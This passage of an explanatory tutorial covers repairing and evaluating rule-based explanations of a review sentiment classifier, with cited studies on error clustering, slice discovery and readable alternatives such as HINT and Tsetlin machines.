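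Sarcasm appears among the disagreements only when the classifier detects it. If the classifier and the rules both label "Loved the 3 a.m. fire alarm" as positive, the review won't be among the disagreements the owner checks. J-Miner's low fidelity on sarcasm suggests that adding a few conditions to the rules won't fix the cases that do appear.

Any rule that fires on a single sentence handles evidence spread over a document poorly. *Hierarchical Interpretation of Neural Text Classification* (Yan, Gui and He, 2022) gives the example of a four-sentence film review. The only favourable sentence calls a documentary about the 1993 Waco siege eye-opening. The other three are about the deaths, the disputed cause of the fire and distrust of the government. The paper's classifier labels the review positive because it gives most weight to the topic of the first sentence. A rule that fires on grim sentences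 would label it negative.

A shift can be hard to tell from chance. Suppose the new site for business travellers supplied 20 of the 1,000 reviews, and the list disagrees with the classifier on four of those 20. That rate is twice the overall one, but chance alone would produce four or more disagreements about one time in eight. The owner can find out which it is by collecting more reviews from that site and running the classifier on them, which requires no labelling by hand.

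### Grouping errors automatically

If the list disagreed with the classifier on 10% of a million reviews, there would be 100,000 disagreements, too many for anyone to read. Otey, Biester and Wilson (2025), in *Representing and Clustering Errors in Offensive Language Detection*, tested how well software can sort a classifier's errors into groups that people recognise. They fine-tuned one model to detect hate speech in English and another to detect hateful and abusive tweets in Levantine Arabic. The models classified 89.3% and 87.9% of the test texts correctly, leaving 196 English errors and 106 Arabic ones.

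They clustered the errors with k-means, using four kinds of vector. The first came from the classifier's last layer and the second from SBERT, the separate sentence encoder. For the third, a language model described the features of each text that might have caused the mistake, and SBERT encoded the description. The fourth combined the SBERT vectors of the text and the description. People saw four texts from one cluster and an intruder from another, and tried to pick the intruder. Three people answered each question, and the table shows how often a majority was right.

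| Vectors | English | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's last layer | 27.8% | 15.8% |
| SBERT | 67.6% | 12.5% |
| Language model's description | 34.3% | 31.6% |
| SBERT plus description | 67.6% | 17.6% |

Otey and colleagues compare these figures with a baseline of 20%, the chance that one person guesses correctly. But the chance that at least two of three people guess correctly is only about 10%, so the weaker results are slightly better than they look. The Arabic percentages are also very imprecise because they are based on so few errors. The best of them must be 6 correct answers out of 19.

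The classifier's own vectors did badly because they mostly grouped the errors by predicted label. In English, 97% of the errors had their cluster's most common predicted label. The owner of the hotel's list already knows the labels, so such clusters would add nothing. SBERT grouped the English errors by the religious, national or other group the text was about. It failed on the Arabic errors, perhaps because the version used was trained on standard Arabic and the tweets were in dialect.

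Grouping by subject helps the owner find a missing condition, such as street noise, because complaints about it will end up together. It is less likely to reveal contrast within a sentence, since "Lovely lobby, but the room was tiny" may be grouped with other sentences about lobbies or rooms. The language model's descriptions were meant to capture hidden features like this, but in English they did only slightly better than the classifier's vectors.

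The descriptions may also be wrong about what caused the errors. In one example, the classifier had labelled a supportive text as hate speech, and the language model listed five features to explain why. It described four of them, including the question form and the ellipsis, as signs of a supportive or otherwise harmless text, so they can't explain the error. The language model could only guess from the text and the two labels. Otey and colleagues leave automatic naming of the clusters to future work, so the owner would still have to name each cluster and check the name on other errors.

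Another approach is to find which features inside the classifier are associated with its errors. Kerrigan and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds each token's vector from a few features out of a large set. Theirs had 6,144 features, of which eight could be active for any token. Their tool ranks the features by how often the classifier is wrong on the texts that activate them. The owner could rank clusters in the same way by how often the list and the classifier disagree. As with phrases, the ranking needs a minimum count, because a rare feature can coincide with disagreements by chance.

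Once the owner has recognised a group, software can help find the rest of it. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to detect whether a comment belongs to a given group, and compared strategies for choosing which comments a person should check next. The best strategies chose the comments the model was least sure about. The tests used online comments whose groups were already known. For comments that readers had marked with "disagree", the model reached 85.8% accuracy after 250 checks, out of 12,504 available. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how common the group is, because always answering "no" would also be accurate for a rare group. Groups with distinctive vocabulary, such as comments about women or Christians, needed only a few hundred checks, while accuracy for some groups defined by readers' reactions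 barely improved with fewer than 1,000. Contrast has a few signal words, like "but" and "shame about", so it may need a number of checks somewhere between the two.

### Adding a rule for contrast

Suppose the owner's edits show that the contrast does matter. The owner builds a cluster of skipgrams such as "lovely … but" and "great … shame about", and adds a rule just above the default that labels a review negative if it contains a contrast phrase. The rule fires on 50 of the 620 reviews that had reached the default. It corrects the 36 missed complaints but mislabels 14 reviews that the default had right, such as "Great stay, but bring earplugs."

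| | Reviews decided | Classifier agrees | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1: "would not return" | 200 | 190 | 95.0% |
| Rule 2: "dirty room", no "praise for staff" | 180 | 150 | 83.3% |
| Rule 3: contrast | 50 | 36 | 72.0% |
| Default: positive | 570 | 546 | 95.8% |
| Whole list | 1,000 | 922 | 92.2% |

Fidelity rises from 90.0% to 92.2%. The new rule is the least precise in the list, but the default improves from 90.3% to 95.8% because the new rule now covers many of the cases the default got wrong.

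The 92.2% overestimates how well the list will do on other reviews, because the owner wrote the rule after reading these ones. The phrases in the cluster came from the same complaints that the rule now fixes, and guests elsewhere will phrase their contrasts differently. Trying several repairs and keeping only those that score well on these reviews would inflate the figure further.

The owner therefore needs to run both the old list and the new one on reviews that were not used in the repair. If rule 3 gained 32 reviews and lost 22 among 1,000 fresh ones, the improvement would be 1.0 point, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to 2.4, so the rule might not help at all. With the same rates on 4,000 fresh reviews, the interval would run from 0.3 to 1.7. Large samples are practical here because the classifier supplies the labels. Better still, the owner could have looked for failures in the tuning set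 and left the test set unread. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) also searches for groups of errors in separate validation data, but it does so because neural models fit their training data too well to make many errors there.

Higher fidelity on fresh reviews still wouldn't show that the classifier responds to contrast, so rule 3 needs the same editing test as the other rules.

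### Comparing the repairs

| Repair | Suits | Added length | Cost to the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split a cluster | Mixed clusters | None if the rule keeps one part; one condition if it needs two | New names to learn |
| Add a rule | Missing conditions, contrast | One rule | The default becomes harder to state |
| Add an exception | Negation, a few misfires with similar wording | One condition | An absence to check |
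| Abstain | Sarcasm, unmatched text, shifts | One condition or threshold | Some reviews have no explanation |

Splitting a cluster is the simplest repair when it works. If the owner separates dirty rooms from muddy boots and rule 2 keeps only the dirty rooms, up to 17 disagreements disappear and the list doesn't get longer. But the owner has to name and check the new clusters, and a split based on few sentences may not recur in a new sample.

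A new rule lengthens the list for every reader, even those interested in other rules. After the repair, the default applies to reviews with no "would not return" phrase, no contrast phrase, and either no dirty room or some praise for staff. Exceptions are short, but each tends to fix very few reviews. An exception for "not a speck of dirt" might fix three, and a rule with ten exceptions of that size would be hard to remember. In a scorecard, a new condition adds only one line, but refitting may change all the other weights.

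The list can abstain on some reviews, leaving them for the classifier or a person to label. Suppose it abstains on the 50 reviews with contrast phrases instead of calling them negative. It then covers 95% of the 1,000 reviews and agrees with the classifier on 886 of those 950, or 93.3%. If the classifier labeled the other 50, the combined labels would match the classifier's on 93.6% of all reviews, but this figure shouldn't count as the rules' fidelity, because the classifier agrees with itself by definition. If a person labeled them, that person would have to read 50 of every 1,000 reviews. If the list abstained too often, its rules would cover only the easy reviews.

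The owner could find no cause for seven of the hotel's disagreements. Writing a rule for each would raise the score on these reviews but probably not on others.

### Rules, weights and what readers trust

When a list of rules needs many repairs, the owner might consider replacing it with weights. *Explainable AI for Text Classification* (Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues, 2024) compared rules with weights on 50,000 IMDB film reviews and found that weights had higher fidelity. It repeated the comparison using the 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 most common words.

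| Surrogate | Form | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | A weight for each word | 0.99–1.00 |
| Naive Bayes | A weight for each word | 0.86–0.90 |
| Decision tree | 20 rules | 0.76–0.88 |
| Boolean rules | One or two rules | 0.55–0.63 |

This is weak evidence about neural classifiers. The model being explained classified 86.3% of reviews correctly, but it was a weighted sum of word counts, so a logistic regression over the same words could copy it almost exactly. The comparison also allowed up to 10,000 weights but only 20 rules. J-Miner's Boolean rules and scorecards explained neural models with far fewer conditions and differed by less than three points on average.

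In the study's second part, 42 people judged explanations from two global methods, the logistic regression and the decision tree, and two methods that explain individual predictions, LIME and Anchors. They classified reviews with and without an explanation, and Cesarini and colleagues treated faster responses as a sign that the explanation was useful. Anchors did best on this measure. But people were more satisfied with the global explanations (3.04 and 2.96 out of 5) than with Anchors (2.62) or LIME (2.55). When 39 people chose the explanation they trusted most, 27 picked the logistic regression, nine the tree, two LIME and one Anchors.

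These answers don't show that the global explanations were more accurate. People who explained their choice mentioned words that were "really related to the movie", which makes an explanation seem plausible. A global list of sensible words can look right even for a review where the classifier relied on something odd. The hotel's readers may trust a tidy list for the same reason, so the owner should publish the list with its known failures.

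### When to train a readable classifier instead

If the repaired rules are still too long or too unfaithful, the owner can stop explaining the classifier and train a more readable one on the true labels. Two approaches have come close to BERT's accuracy or exceeded it.

Yan and colleagues' HINT is a neural network with built-in explanations. It computes two vectors for each sentence, one to help predict the label and one for the sentence's topic. It then blends the label vectors of sentences with similar topics and averages the results to classify the document. The user sees the important words, a sentiment for each sentence and the document's main topics.

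A Tsetlin machine is closer to a set of rules. It learns clauses such as "basketball and winning and team and olympic", which vote for or against a label. Each clause has a counter for each word, which rewards and penalties move up or down during training. The counter's value determines whether the clause includes the word. *Clusters are All You Need* (Gao, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) used clusters to add knowledge from BERT. The researchers grouped news articles into 200 clusters by their BERT vectors, and trained a Tsetlin machine to recognise each cluster from its words. They then added the most characteristic words of a text's cluster to the text's own words, and trained an ordinary Tsetlin machine on the result.

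| Texts | Model | Accuracy | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | HINT | 89.1% | 87.6% |
| Yelp health-care reviews | HINT | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Guardian news, 5 topics | HINT | 95.4% | 94.3% |
| AG News, 4 topics | Tsetlin machine | 94.8% | 95.7% |
| New York Times, 9 topics | Tsetlin machine | 93.7% | 94.8% |
| DBpedia, 14 categories | Tsetlin machine | 99.1% | 99.4% |
| Reuters, 8 topics | Tsetlin machine | 97.9% | 98.3% |
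| Reuters, 52 topics | Tsetlin machine | 95.3% | 94.3% |

The BERT figures in the Tsetlin rows are for the large version. The clusters improved the Tsetlin machine's accuracy, which without them was only 88.3% on AG News and 84.6% on the 52-topic Reuters dataset.

Neither model is as readable as the hotel's list. HINT's labels still come from a neural network, so its explanations need testing. Removing the 60 words it ranked highest lowered its accuracy on film reviews by 4.6 points, compared with 2.3 for a rival method. This is some evidence that the words matter. Three people rated its explanations 4.28 out of 5 for faithfulness, but they couldn't see what the network used, so they were probably rating plausibility.

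The Tsetlin machine used 2,000 clauses, too many to read. It also needs BERT or a similar model to assign every new text to a cluster, and the words added from that cluster may not describe the text. In an example from Gao, Yadav and colleagues, an article about a soccer match gains the words "basketball" and "olympic". A clause containing "basketball" can then fire on an article that never mentions basketball, and a reader who checks the clause against the article will think the model is wrong. All five of their datasets are labeled by topic, and topics have distinctive vocabularies, so the results may not hold for sentiment.

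The hotel could replace the classifier with the cluster list fitted to the true labels, which gets 90.3% of the test reviews right, compared with 92.0% for the classifier. If the owner only uses the labels to decide which reviews to answer first, 17 more mistakes per 1,000 reviews may be acceptable in exchange for a model that anyone can read, and fidelity to the old classifier would no longer matter. If mistakes have serious consequences, the owner may prefer to keep the classifier and accept an imperfect account of it. An auditor examining someone else's classifier doesn't have this choice, because a new model wouldn't explain the labels that people have already received.
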